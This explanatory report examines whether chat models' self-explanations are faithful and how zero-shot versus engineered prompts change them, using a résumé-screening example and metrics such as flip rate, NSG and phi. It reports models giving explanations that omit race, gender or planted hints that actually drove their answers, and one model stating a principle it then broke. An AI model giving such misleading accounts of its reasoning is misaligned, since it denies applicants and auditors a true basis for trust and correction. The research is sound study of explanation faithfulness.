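# Do chat-model explanations depend on the prompt? Zero-shot and engineered prompts compared

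## What a chat model's explanation is and how prompts differ

Chat models are large language models trained to follow instructions in conversation. People use them to draft text and answer questions, and organisations use them to help with decisions about people, such as hiring. A user can also ask a chat model why it gave a particular answer, and it will usually give a fluent reason. Researchers study how closely that reason matches what actually produced the answer, and how much the match depends on how the user asked.

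*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that roughly 90 percent of employers "allegedly" rely on AI tools to filter and rank candidates. Suppose one such employer has a chat model screen applications for a senior software engineer. One résumé lists a bachelor's degree in biology, 2016 to 2020, and the model answers "no". The applicant types "Why did you turn me down?" and gets a polite sentence about relevant experience. An auditor looking into the same decision writes a half-page prompt with the job description, two sample explanations and an instruction to go through the résumé line by line, and gets a short list with the biology degree at the top. A reader can't tell from the two explanations alone which to believe, or whether the auditor's prompt uncovered the reason for the rejection or just produced a tidier one.

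The core of this case comes from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, in which Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested it on Llama 2, an open-weight chat model from Meta.

### Who explains, and in what form

A self-explanation is an explanation from the same model that made the decision. An external explainer is a different chat model that is given the résumé and the "no" and asked to explain the first model's behaviour. Before chat models, according to Madsen and colleagues, a separate model or algorithm generated the explanation, sometimes with almost no connection to the classifier in question. A self-explanation comes from the same weights (the learned numbers that fix a model's behaviour) as the decision, so in principle the model could draw on whatever led to the "no".

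Researchers disagree about whether a chat model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any information about how it reached that answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. They then had further models use the text to predict how the first model would answer similar questions. The model's own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on their measure. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models have no information about how they reached their answers, but the difference is small, and another model that saw only the question and the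 answer could supply most of the useful content.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, begin by observing that models explain themselves in whatever style the user's instructions call for. Four forms of explanation recur in the research, and the rejected application can illustrate all of them.

| Form | What the user requests | What might come back |
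|---|---|---|
| Free text | A reason in ordinary prose | "The applicant's background does not match the software experience this post requires." |
| Feature attribution | The parts of the résumé that mattered, as a list or with scores | "Bachelor in Biology" |
| Redaction | The résumé with the words that mattered blanked out | "2016–2020: [blank] at University Y" |
| Counterfactual explanation | A small edit that would turn the "no" into a "yes" | "2016–2020: BSc in CS at University Y" |

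The counterfactual is a real output from Llama 2, given when Madsen and colleagues limited the edit to five words; the other entries are made up to match it. The forms differ in how much they imply about the model's answers to other résumés. If the feature attribution or the redaction is right, the model should be unable to decide once the identified words are removed. If the counterfactual is right, the edited résumé should get a "yes", and it did when Madsen and colleagues submitted it in a fresh session. The free-text sentence implies very little, since it does not identify any résumé that would have got a different answer. An applicant who simply asks "why" will nearly always get a free-text explanation.

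A counterfactual can also expose a reason that nobody would volunteer. Madsen and colleagues give the example of Amazon's hiring system. The company found in 2018 that the system counted membership of a "women's chess club" against a candidate but membership of a "chess club" in their favour. A counterfactual edit that deletes the word "women's" shows this bias, which a paragraph about overall fit could hide.

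### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what drives the model's behaviour, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives formal definitions along these lines. Plausibility varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that medical terminology may persuade a patient, while a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. Because faithfulness depends on how the text relates to the model, no reader can judge it from the text alone.

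Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, give a hiring example in which a model's explanation doesn't match what drove its decision. They gave Anthropic's chat model Claude Sonnet 4 the same résumé twice, once under the name Tamika Williams with "she/her" and once under the name Todd Baker with "he/him". The prompt described a competitive post with over 200 applicants and 20 interview places. Williams got a "yes". The model's explanation mentioned her career in government and military work and a résumé that could look more polished, but treated her twenty years of experience and engineering degree as outweighing both. Baker got a "no" with an explanation that cited his military background and the résumé's dated format, and most readers would accept either explanation if they saw it alone.

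One such pair proves little, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. The pattern across the whole set is stronger evidence. The interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black and for female candidates. Karvonen and Marks then checked the 63 résumés where the decision changed when the name and pronoun did, and found none where the written reasoning acknowledged race or gender.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such unmentioned factors. The pipeline edits one attribute of an application at a time, tests for a statistically significant shift in decisions, and checks whether the model cites the attribute as a reason when the decision flipped. Across seven models acting as résumé screeners, it found unmentioned gender effects in five, all in favour of women, and unmentioned effects of Black-associated names in five, mostly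 of about 3 to 5 percentage points. In a loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive obstacle in one application and as tolerable in another that differed by a sentence about religion. Arcuschin and colleagues note that an unmentioned factor need not be illegitimate. Omitting it still makes the explanation less faithful, whether or not the model is concealing anything.

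An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing or unhelpful. If the screening model had rejected the biologist because the résumé used two columns, and gave that as its reason, the applicant would assume it had malfunctioned, but the explanation would be faithful. Agarwal and colleagues use the example of the factorial of five. A model may have memorised that the result is 120, and a student would learn nothing from a faithful account of that. The plausible explanation (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) would teach the student the method, but it may have no bearing on how the model got the answer. Madsen and colleagues describe an extreme case for redaction, in which a model blanks out the entire text. That explanation would be faithful, because no decision could follow from what remained, but useless. They did not see models do this in practice.

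The property a user needs depends on the use. The multiplication serves the student well, but a rejected applicant who plans to retrain, or a regulator who suspects discrimination, needs to know what influenced the decision. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that ordinary training makes explanations less suitable for these users, because models learn from human writing and developers then tune them on ratings from people who reward answers that sound coherent, which is close to rewarding plausibility directly. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurement, and it does not show that self-explanations are empty. In experiments by Mayne and colleagues on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explanations from every model helped observers predict its behaviour. However, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observer models to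 the wrong prediction. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between two equal groups of pedestrians and declined to swerve, giving as its principle that it should not take active measures. It did swerve when the sexes of the two groups were exchanged.

### From the plain request to the engineered prompt

A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, defines zero-shot prompting by the absence of worked examples. For the rejected application, a zero-shot prompt could be as short as this:

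```
You answered "no" to the application above.
Explain why in one or two sentences.
```

An engineered prompt adds structure to try to improve the result. The most familiar addition is worked examples, which make it a few-shot prompt. Researchers also call this approach in-context learning, because the model picks up the pattern from the prompt without retraining.

```
Example: no nursing licence, answer "no". Explanation: the post requires a licence.
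Now explain your "no" to the application above in the same way.
```

*A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that the selection and composition of examples in a prompt can strongly influence what a model does. Explanations pose a further problem, and researchers disagree about it. Agarwal and colleagues propose few-shot prompts with examples of faithful explanations as a promising way to get more faithful explanations. Madsen and colleagues refuse to use any examples, because they would have to be true explanations of the model's behaviour and no human can supply those. This objection is serious because the nursing example can teach a model to name one concrete item in the application, but not which item mattered. If every example blames a missing qualification, the next explanation may blame one too.

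In a chain-of-thought prompt, the user has the model write out reasoning steps before it answers:

```
Decide whether to interview this applicant for the senior software engineer post.
Reason step by step about the résumé, then finish with "yes" or "no".
```

The original chain-of-thought method required users to write new worked steps for every kind of task, but a later version needed no examples (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). That version is little more than the phrase "Let's think step by step", which *The Prompt Canvas* (2024) lists among its step-by-step techniques. Many papers call it "zero-shot chain-of-thought", which is correct by their definition because it contains no examples. But an applicant who asks "why" does not add the phrase. This report groups it with the engineered prompts because the comparison is between what ordinary users type and what experts build, and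 "zero-shot prompt" here means only the plain request.

Chain-of-thought prompts can also change the decision being explained, because the model writes its reasoning first and then generates the decision with that reasoning in its context. When the applicant asks "why" after the model has answered "no", the explanation comes too late to change the answer. A difference between the two explanations may therefore reflect a difference between two decisions. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a related worry that asking for an explanation can itself affect the prediction.

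Other additions include a plan that the model must draw up first, a role ("You are an employment lawyer"), and a critique stage. The Prompt Report files roles under zero-shot techniques, again because they involve no examples; a role that someone adds to get a better explanation is still engineering in the sense that matters here. The critique stage follows a technique called Self-Refine, in which a model gives feedback on its own output and revises it until it meets a stopping condition:

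```
List every reason in your explanation that did not affect your "no".
Rewrite the explanation without those reasons.
```

A more structured prompt does not guarantee a better result, even on the simpler measure of accuracy. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites experiments in which adding chain-of-thought instructions to o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that already reasoned before answering, was associated with accuracy losses of up to 36.3 percent. It also reports gains elsewhere, such as in mathematical reasoning.

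### Why dependence on the prompt bears on trust

An applicant asks for an explanation once, in whatever words come to mind. Madsen and colleagues build their standard around this kind of user. They want explanations to be faithful under every natural phrasing, and they regard even one phrasing that yields unfaithful explanations as a significant problem. A method that works only with the auditor's half-page prompt does not meet that standard for the applicant, however well it works for the auditor. An employer could help by putting the prompt behind a button marked "Explain this decision", but this would not cover follow-up questions that the applicant typed.

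An auditor can choose among many reasonable prompts, and that choice can change the finding. Even trivial changes to a prompt can affect a model's answers. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring models, found that the order of two résumés significantly altered which one a model selected. Karvonen and Marks found that Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o all showed a racial gap in interview rates of 6 to 9 percentage points when the prompt described Meta as the employer and asked for only a yes or no. When the prompt required reasoning first, the gap was no longer measurable. It came back when they also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates (with an older Claude model, because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone under that instruction). An auditor who had run only the second version would have concluded that all three models were fair. These results concern decisions,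 but an auditor of explanations has the same choice of prompts and so also needs to show that other reasonable prompts would have led to the same finding.

Madsen and colleagues observe that if an explanation is wrong under one prompt, another prompt might have produced a correct one, so a single failure does not show that the model is incapable, though a user who asked that way would still have been misinformed. Prompt sensitivity is how much a result changes when the prompt changes but the question does not. Herrewijnen and colleagues complain that existing tests of faithfulness rarely measure it as a separate variable.

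Whether an explanation stays the same when the prompt changes is a separate question from whether a better prompt makes it more faithful. Consistency can make an explanation look sound even when it is wrong. The model that rejected Todd Baker could have cited his military background under twenty different prompts, and the explanation could have been wrong each time. A more specific explanation isn't necessarily more faithful either. If a critique stage replaced the biologist's polite sentence with a clear reference to the degree, most readers would see an improvement, whether or not the degree had affected the decision.

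## Measuring stability and faithfulness

Rewriting a prompt can change the model's answer, the content of its explanation, or the faithfulness of that explanation, so a tester needs to measure each separately. The screening model might switch from "no" to "yes". It might keep the "no" but cite the applicant's experience instead of the degree. Or it might give the same "no" for the same stated reason, although the new prompt has changed what the decision depends on. It makes sense to count the changed answers first and compare explanations only where the answer stayed the same, since explanations of different decisions need not agree.

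An explanation can be stable across prompts and still be wrong. Suppose each application has four features (degree, experience, skills and postcode) and a tester asks the model to rank them by importance under ten different prompts. The model always puts the degree first and the postcode last. The tester then edits the application one feature at a time. The model still rejects it when given a computer science degree, more experience or a longer list of skills, but accepts it with a different postcode. The stable ranking therefore put last the only feature whose change altered the decision. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about their own method. They chose a prompt format because it produced reproducible rankings, but they did not count that as evidence that the rankings were right.

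Explanations can also change with the prompt and still be faithful. If either of two reasons would be enough for a model to reject the applicant, its explanation might include one under a plain prompt and the other under an engineered prompt. Both explanations could be faithful, though incomplete.

### Measuring stability

For rankings, the usual measure is Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of features in two rankings:

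tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose the plain prompt produces the ranking degree, experience, skills, postcode, and an engineered prompt produces experience, degree, postcode, skills. Four features make six pairs. The rankings order two pairs differently (degree and experience, skills and postcode) and the other four the same way, so tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average about 0.

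*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) uses tau to compare explanations from three kinds of prompt. The models had to decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as two shop listings for one camera. They gave each feature a numerical score, but the comparison uses only the order of the features, because the scores are more likely to change from prompt to prompt.

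Tau gives every pair of features equal weight. With four features, swapping the top two gives a tau of 0.67, and so does swapping the bottom two. An applicant who wants to know the main reason would care much more about the top swap, so it's worth also reporting how often the top feature matches. Tau can take only seven values with four features, which makes a single comparison very coarse, so an average over many applications is more informative.

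Counterfactual explanations have no ranking, so Teofili and colleagues compared their wording. They turned each edited record into a list of word counts, gave more weight to words that are rare in the collection (TF-IDF), and took the cosine similarity of the two lists. The similarity is 1 when the weighted counts are proportional and 0 when the texts share no words.

Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two edits reflect the same reason. If one counterfactual résumé changes the degree and another changes the last employer, the reasons differ, but the similarity is high because nearly all the remaining text is identical. Comparing only the edited words avoids this, but it would treat "BSc in CS" and "computer science degree" as different because they share no words. For a record with named fields, checking whether both edits changed the same field is simpler and probably better.

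### Flip rate and the redaction check

Stability measures compare explanations with each other. A test of faithfulness has to compare an explanation with the model's behaviour, and counterfactual explanations make this easy because each one implies a prediction. The self-consistency check from Madsen and colleagues works like this for the rejected biologist:

1. Ask the model for its decision on the résumé and record the "no".
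2. Ask for a minimal edit that would make it answer "yes".
3. Open a new session and submit the edited résumé with the original decision prompt.
4. Count the explanation as faithful if the answer is now "yes".

The edited résumé needs a new session because the chat history contains a request for a résumé that gets a "yes", and the model might answer "yes" simply because the user asked for that result. The decision prompt must also stay the same, or a changed answer could come from the prompt rather than the edit.

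The flip rate, which Teofili and colleagues call validity, is the number of counterfactuals that change the model's answer divided by the number tested. Madsen and colleagues asked for edits towards the opposite of the correct label, so a model that had misjudged a positive film review as negative could pass without changing a word. They therefore kept only the cases the model had classified correctly. Teofili and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the new answer with the model's own earlier answer. This keeps the model's wrong decisions in the test, which are often the ones people most want explained.

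The flip rate also depends on how refusals are handled. Madsen and colleagues discarded them. If a model refuses 40 of 100 requests and 54 of the other 60 edits change the answer, the flip rate is 0.90 without the refusals and 0.54 with them. When one prompt produces more refusals than another, this choice can determine which prompt looks better.

A flip shows that the edit was enough to change the answer, but not that the edit was minimal or that the edited feature was the main reason for the rejection. A model could flip the answer every time by replacing the whole résumé with an ideal candidate's, so evaluators should limit the size of the edit, or at least report the number of changed words with the flip rate.

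Feature attributions and redactions need a different check. For a feature attribution, Madsen and colleagues had the model list the important words and then replaced those words with a marker. For a redaction, the model inserted the markers itself. In both cases they submitted the redacted text in a new session and counted the explanation as faithful if the model answered "unknown".

The check depends on the decision prompt allowing "unknown" as an answer. If the screening model can only choose between "yes" and "no", it will probably answer "no" for a heavily redacted résumé, and a good explanation will seem to have failed the check. Madsen and colleagues therefore mentioned the redaction markers and offered "unknown" in every decision prompt, including those for unredacted text. With Llama 2 70B, the instruction about markers had little effect on accuracy.

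Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) criticise the test in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* because it doesn't limit how many words can be removed, so a completely blank text would pass. One remedy is to blank out the same number of words at random and see how often the model answers "unknown". If it does so nearly as often as when the words named in the explanation are removed, the explanation has identified very little.

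### The occlusion curve

The redaction check gives a pass or a fail. An occlusion curve also tests whether the features are ranked in the right order. The tester removes the top-ranked features in steps, measures the model's performance after each step, and takes the area under the curve. A better ranking makes performance fall quickly, which gives a smaller area. Teofili and colleagues removed 10, 20, 33, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the features and measured performance with the F1 score, which balances missed matches against false ones.

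For example, two rankings of the four résumé features could both put the postcode last, while one puts the degree first and the other puts skills first.

| Features removed | Performance: degree, experience, skills | Performance: skills, experience, degree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Two | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Three | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.38 for the ranking that starts with the degree and 0.56 for the other. The curves end at the same height because the same three features have been removed by then, so the areas differ only because of the order of removal.

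The area also depends on where the curve starts. On the camera records, the F1 score before any removal was 0.97 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.62 for Llama 3.1 8B. A weaker model will tend to have a smaller area, which looks like greater faithfulness, because its curve starts lower. The same problem arises when an engineered prompt changes the model's accuracy as well as its explanations. Dividing each curve by its starting value helps. So does measuring agreement with the model's original answers instead of with the correct labels, since F1 can rise when a tester removes a feature that caused a mistake.

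### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature can matter to a decision in two ways, and Pawar and colleagues score them separately. The necessity score is the share of trials in which changing the feature changes the answer. The sufficiency score is the share in which the answer survives when that feature stays and the tester masks the others:

necessity = trials where changing the feature changes the answer / valid trials

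sufficiency = trials where keeping only the feature preserves the answer / valid trials

Each modified input was tested three times. If replacing the degree changes the screening model's answer in two of the three trials, the degree has a necessity score of 0.67. The tester can then check whether the features the model named first also have the highest scores, and whether a feature it left out scores higher than one it cited.

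Necessity and sufficiency scores often disagree. Suppose the model rejects anyone who lacks either a relevant degree or software experience, and the biologist lacks both. Gaining only one wouldn't change the decision, so neither gap is necessary for the rejection, but each is sufficient. An explanation that cites the missing degree would fail a necessity test and pass a sufficiency test, and it's hard to call it false.

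Sufficiency scores should be compared with a baseline. If the screening model rejects nearly everyone, a résumé with everything masked except the postcode will also be rejected, and the postcode will score close to 1. The score is more informative when there are many possible answers, as when Pawar and colleagues had models choose one of 13 financial advisors for a client. But the list of advisors stayed visible throughout that task, so the score describes what is sufficient given the list.

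The way a tester changes a feature also affects the result. In the advisor task, Pawar and colleagues compared two methods on two Claude models. The top-cited feature had a mean necessity score of 0.615 when they replaced its value with a very different one, and 0.531 when they marked it as unknown. The order of the top three features was the same under both methods. But when they used similar values in a task about risky prompts, the pattern almost disappeared, and the top feature scored 0.311, compared with 0.706 for a strongly contrasting replacement. A low necessity score can therefore mean that the change was too small to matter. Comparing scores from two prompts makes little sense unless the tester changed the features in the same way for both.

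### Normalized simulatability gain

The checks so far need an explanation that points to particular words or fields. For ordinary prose, a tester can ask whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. The observer, usually another chat model, sees the original application, the model's answer and a similar application, and predicts the answer to the similar one. It then predicts again with the explanation in view. Mayne and colleagues define normalized simulatability gain (NSG) as the share of the observer's errors that the explanations remove:

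NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 80 percent of the time without explanations and 84 percent with them, NSG is 0.04 / 0.20, or 0.2. A rise from 60 to 64 percent gives only 0.1, because there were twice as many errors to remove. A value of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they did not change the observer's accuracy, and a negative value means they lowered it. Across the 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested, values ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

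NSG is unstable when few errors remain, because it divides by the remaining errors. With a starting accuracy of 98 percent, a gain of one percentage point gives an NSG of 0.5 and a loss of one point gives −0.5. Mayne and colleagues warn about this and treat the choice of observer and test questions as part of the measurement. They averaged over five observer models so that the result would not depend on one model's abilities.

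The similar cases also have to be close enough to the original for the explanation to apply to them. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Asking the observer whether the same model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill tests a belief about banknotes that isn't in the explanation. To avoid this, Mayne and colleagues used pairs of real cases that differed in at most two recorded features. For the screening model, these would be pairs of real applications that differ in, say, degree and length of experience.

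Any useful information in an explanation can raise NSG, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. For example, an explanation that spells out the obvious approach to a problem can help an observer who would have missed that approach. This is a reason to report the observer's accuracy without explanations alongside the gain.

### Influence, mention and phi

Another way to test free-text explanations is to insert a cue and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model has to say whether this was to be helpful or to take credit. The model answers "to be helpful". When the tester adds one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stays late, the model answers "to take credit". The changed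 answer shows that the cue had influence. The new explanation mentions the cue if it cites the secrecy, but omits it if it discusses only the unfinished report.

Each cue falls into one of four groups:

| | Explanation mentions the cue | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Cue changes the answer | a | b |
| Cue does not change the answer | c | d |

An older test looks only at the top row and reports the share of influential cues that the explanations mention. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole input as its explanation, which tells the reader nothing about which words mattered. They use all four groups and calculate the correlation between influence and mention, known as the phi coefficient:

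phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The score is 1 if the explanations mention the influential cues and no others, and about 0 if mention is unrelated to influence. If a model mentions every cue, its mentions don't distinguish influential cues from the rest. The formula then divides zero by zero, which Cheah and colleagues count as zero. They also use the match between influence and mention as a reward for training models.

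Take 100 cues, of which 20 change the answer, and two prompts that ask for a short and a long explanation.

| | Short-answer prompt | Long-answer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Influential cues mentioned | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Other cues mentioned | 10 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Phi | about 0.38 | about 0.18 |

For the short answers, phi is (10 × 70 − 10 × 10) / √(20 × 80 × 20 × 80), which is 600 / 1,600, or 0.375. For the long answers, it is (18 × 24 − 2 × 56) / √(20 × 80 × 74 × 26), which is roughly 320 / 1,755, or 0.18. Asking for more detail led the explanations to mention more cues but made them worse at distinguishing influential cues from the rest. The long explanations left out only two influential cues, but about three quarters of the cues they mentioned had made no difference to the answer. On the older test, the long-answer prompt would have scored 90 percent and the short-answer prompt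 50 percent.

The better prompt depends on the reader. An auditor looking for hidden bias might accept 56 false leads to miss only two real ones, because each lead is easy to check by editing the application. An applicant who gets one explanation and can't check it may be better off with the short version.

Siegel and colleagues observed this trade-off in real models. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, had a higher phi when they told it to keep its explanations concise than when they asked for comprehensive ones. All their prompts contained ten worked questions with answers, so they did not test a zero-shot prompt. Some prompts also included explanations written by people, and the models' explanations became longer or shorter to match. A few-shot prompt can therefore change phi just by changing how much the model writes. Comparisons between few-shot and zero-shot prompts should hold explanation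 length constant.

Phi also depends on how many of the cues are influential, which depends largely on the tester's choices. In one of Siegel and colleagues' tasks, only 1.4 percent of the inserted words changed Qwen's answer. When influential cues are that rare, needless mentions lower phi much more than omissions do, which can reverse which prompt scores higher. Suppose a brief prompt leads to mentions of 40 percent of influential cues and 2 percent of the others, while a detailed prompt leads to mentions of 80 and 20 percent. If half of the cues are influential, phi is 0.47 for the brief prompt and 0.60 for the detailed one. If only 1.4 percent are, phi is 0.28 for the brief prompt and 0.17 for the detailed one, although the mention rates are the same.

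To fix this, Siegel and colleagues propose a measure called F-AUROC. The tester runs the same model with several instructions about length, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". Each instruction gives one point on a graph, which plots the share of influential cues mentioned against the share of non-influential cues mentioned. The area under the outer edge of these points is 0.5 if mentions carry no information and 1 if the explanations mention every influential cue and no others. The two prompts with 20 influential cues in 100 would together give about 0.72. Both axes are shares within a row of the table, so the balance of influential and non-influential cues no longer affects the score.

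But F-AUROC describes what a model can do over a range of explanation lengths, and an applicant receives only one explanation. It also combines results from prompts that a tester may want to compare. To compare zero-shot with engineered prompts, the tester would have to run the full set of length instructions for each, and also report the results at the length users get.

To decide whether an explanation mentioned a cue, Siegel and colleagues searched for the inserted word or another form of it. This method misses synonyms, and it would count as a mention even a remark that the word "secretly" is irrelevant. They tried using a chat model as the judge, but early results suggested that this might introduce other errors. Inserting one cue at a time also misses redundant reasons. If the résumé already gives the model enough grounds for a "no", an added weakness won't change the answer, even if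 the model would have rejected the applicant for that weakness alone.

### Objections to the tests

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with each other and not with the process that produced them. A model's answers and explanations could come from separate internal processes that happen to agree, or its consistent output could conceal its real reasoning. Self-consistency is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. When they ran existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests gave different results, which is hard to explain if they all measure one property.

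Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, goes partway toward examining the model's internal workings. It estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. If "biology" contributed most to the answer "no" but hardly affected the explanation, the patterns diverge. CC-SHAP makes these estimates by masking parts of the input and observing the model's output probabilities, so it still examines the model largely from outside. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP, too, measures self-consistency.

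I think the objection is right about the word "faithfulness" but less damaging for most uses. An applicant who asks what to change needs to know how the model would treat a different résumé, and a flip rate or an NSG score measures that without access to the model's internals. If consistency is necessary for faithfulness, a clear failure is also evidence against an explanation. These tests can't rule out that a model behaves consistently only when tested.

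Herrewijnen and colleagues object to the edited inputs. A résumé with gaps is an unnatural document, and a model may refuse to judge it or fill the gaps from general knowledge. Some models still predict the sentiment of a review after every emotional word is removed. Text that a model has edited itself may also contain patterns it favours, which could help it pass a check for the wrong reason. Removing a comma can be enough to change an answer, so a tester who edits the degree on a résumé and sees the answer change can't be sure that the degree caused it.

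Better edits solve part of this problem. Pawar and colleagues replaced profile fields with other valid values, Siegel and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of insertions that read most naturally, and Mayne and colleagues used real cases throughout. These methods don't separate a feature's effect from the model's general sensitivity to prompt changes, so the tester also needs a control. If changing the degree flips 30 of 100 decisions, and harmless changes to punctuation or wording flip 12, much of the degree's apparent influence may be prompt sensitivity. Repeating the unedited prompt shows how many decisions flip from random variation alone.

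Explanations are also criticised for leaving out cues that influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, studied chain-of-thought prompts with a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. Under the usual test, reasoning counts as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer and the text never mentions it. At least 80 percent of cases failed this test for every model, task and type of hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a short text cannot list everything that influenced an answer, so many of these explanations may be incomplete rather than false.

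As evidence, they replaced the failed reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent, so the written reasoning had affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint. This test measures whether the answer depends on the text, while phi measures whether the text reports what the answer depends on. The test can't be applied to an explanation that someone requests after the decision.

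The other evidence comes from repeated sampling. Their measure, faithful@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples in which the model followed the hint, c is the number of those samples that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor hint, the small model Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.9 for 16 samples, while two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or was given as black squares beside an answer.

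The high faithful@k figure is possible even if a model rarely mentions the hint. If only 10 percent of its explanations mention it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is about 81 percent. So faithful@k can show that a model is able to mention a hint, but at that rate a user who asks once will usually get an explanation without it. The metadata and black-square results also suggest that lack of space is not the whole reason for the omissions. Zaman and Srivastava do establish that omitting a cue is not proof of false reasoning, and a tester should report it as an omission. But an explanation that omits the deciding factor still fails the rejected applicant, even if everything in it is true.

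## Fixing the form of the request

Before comparing wordings, a tester has to fix the form of the request: whether the explanation comes before or after the answer, which session the check runs in, how large an edit the model may make, and which names it may use for the features. Some of these choices can move a score by tens of percentage points even when the wording barely changes. If two prompts differ in both form and wording, the tester can't tell which difference produced the result.

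### The order of answer and explanation

When a model answers first and then explains, the explanation depends on both the input and the answer, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). When the model explains first, it infers the answer from that explanation.

Asking for the explanation before the decision can change the decision, just as a chain-of-thought prompt can. The explanation may then be faithful to the decision that followed it, but give the applicant no information about the decision that the employer's usual prompt produced.

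In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) tried both orders on ChatGPT. They gave it 100 sentences from film reviews and asked it to classify each as positive or negative and score the importance of every word from −1 to 1. In a shorter version of each prompt, the model listed only the few most important words.

| Request | Correct answers |
|---|---|
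| Answer only | 92% |
| Answer, then score every word | 88% |
| Score every word, then answer | 85% |
| Answer, then list the top words | 83% |
| List the top words, then answer | 80% |

Accuracy was three points lower in both versions when the model explained first. With 100 sentences, that is a net difference of three reviews, which could easily be chance. The gap between 92 and 80 percent is harder to dismiss as chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that scores for single words represent poorly how anyone judges a review, so a model that has to base its answer on them does worse. In a maths problem, by contrast, each reasoning step supplies something the next one needs.

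Accuracy also fell when ChatGPT answered first. The instruction to explain was already in the prompt, but the model had not yet written the explanation, so the explanation can't have caused the drop. Putting the answer first therefore does not guarantee that a request for an explanation leaves the decision unchanged. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to evidence that even adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can lower accuracy. The safest method is to ask for the decision alone, record it, and request the explanation in a second message.

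Neither order produced clearly more faithful explanations. One test measured how far ChatGPT's stated confidence fell when the words it had scored highest were missing. The fall was larger when it answered first (0.27, against 0.19 when it explained first). Occlusion, a conventional method that rates each word by deleting it and observing the effect, also scored higher under the answer-first prompt (0.20, against 0.15), so ChatGPT's confidence probably just reacted more to deletions under that prompt. Explaining first did better on another test, where deleting the single top word changed the answer in 16 percent of cases, against 7 percent when the model answered first.

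Huang and colleagues warn against comparing the two orders directly, because the same weights with a different prompt behave like a different model. Each explanation therefore applies only to decisions made under its own prompt. If the model explained before it answered, the tester must also ask for an explanation first when submitting the edited résumé, and then ignore the new explanation. Using a plain yes-or-no prompt instead would compare an explanation of one decision process with the behaviour of another.

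Their tests were also too coarse to detect a small difference. ChatGPT stated its confidence in round numbers, and deleting a word didn't change that number for 82.6 percent of words when it explained first and 54.5 percent when it answered first. Siegel and colleagues later compared the two orders with their own measures on newer models, including Qwen 2.5 72B, and again found no gain in faithfulness from explaining first. They suggest that the models may not have needed to reason before answering these tasks, in which case the order would matter little. The result could be different on problems that a model can't solve without writing out steps.

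When a model reasons before it replies, the order of the visible text may not be the order in which the model worked. A prompt can require the "no" to come first, but the model may already have gone through the résumé in hidden reasoning. The tester should therefore keep both the order of the reply and the amount of reasoning the same across the prompts being compared.

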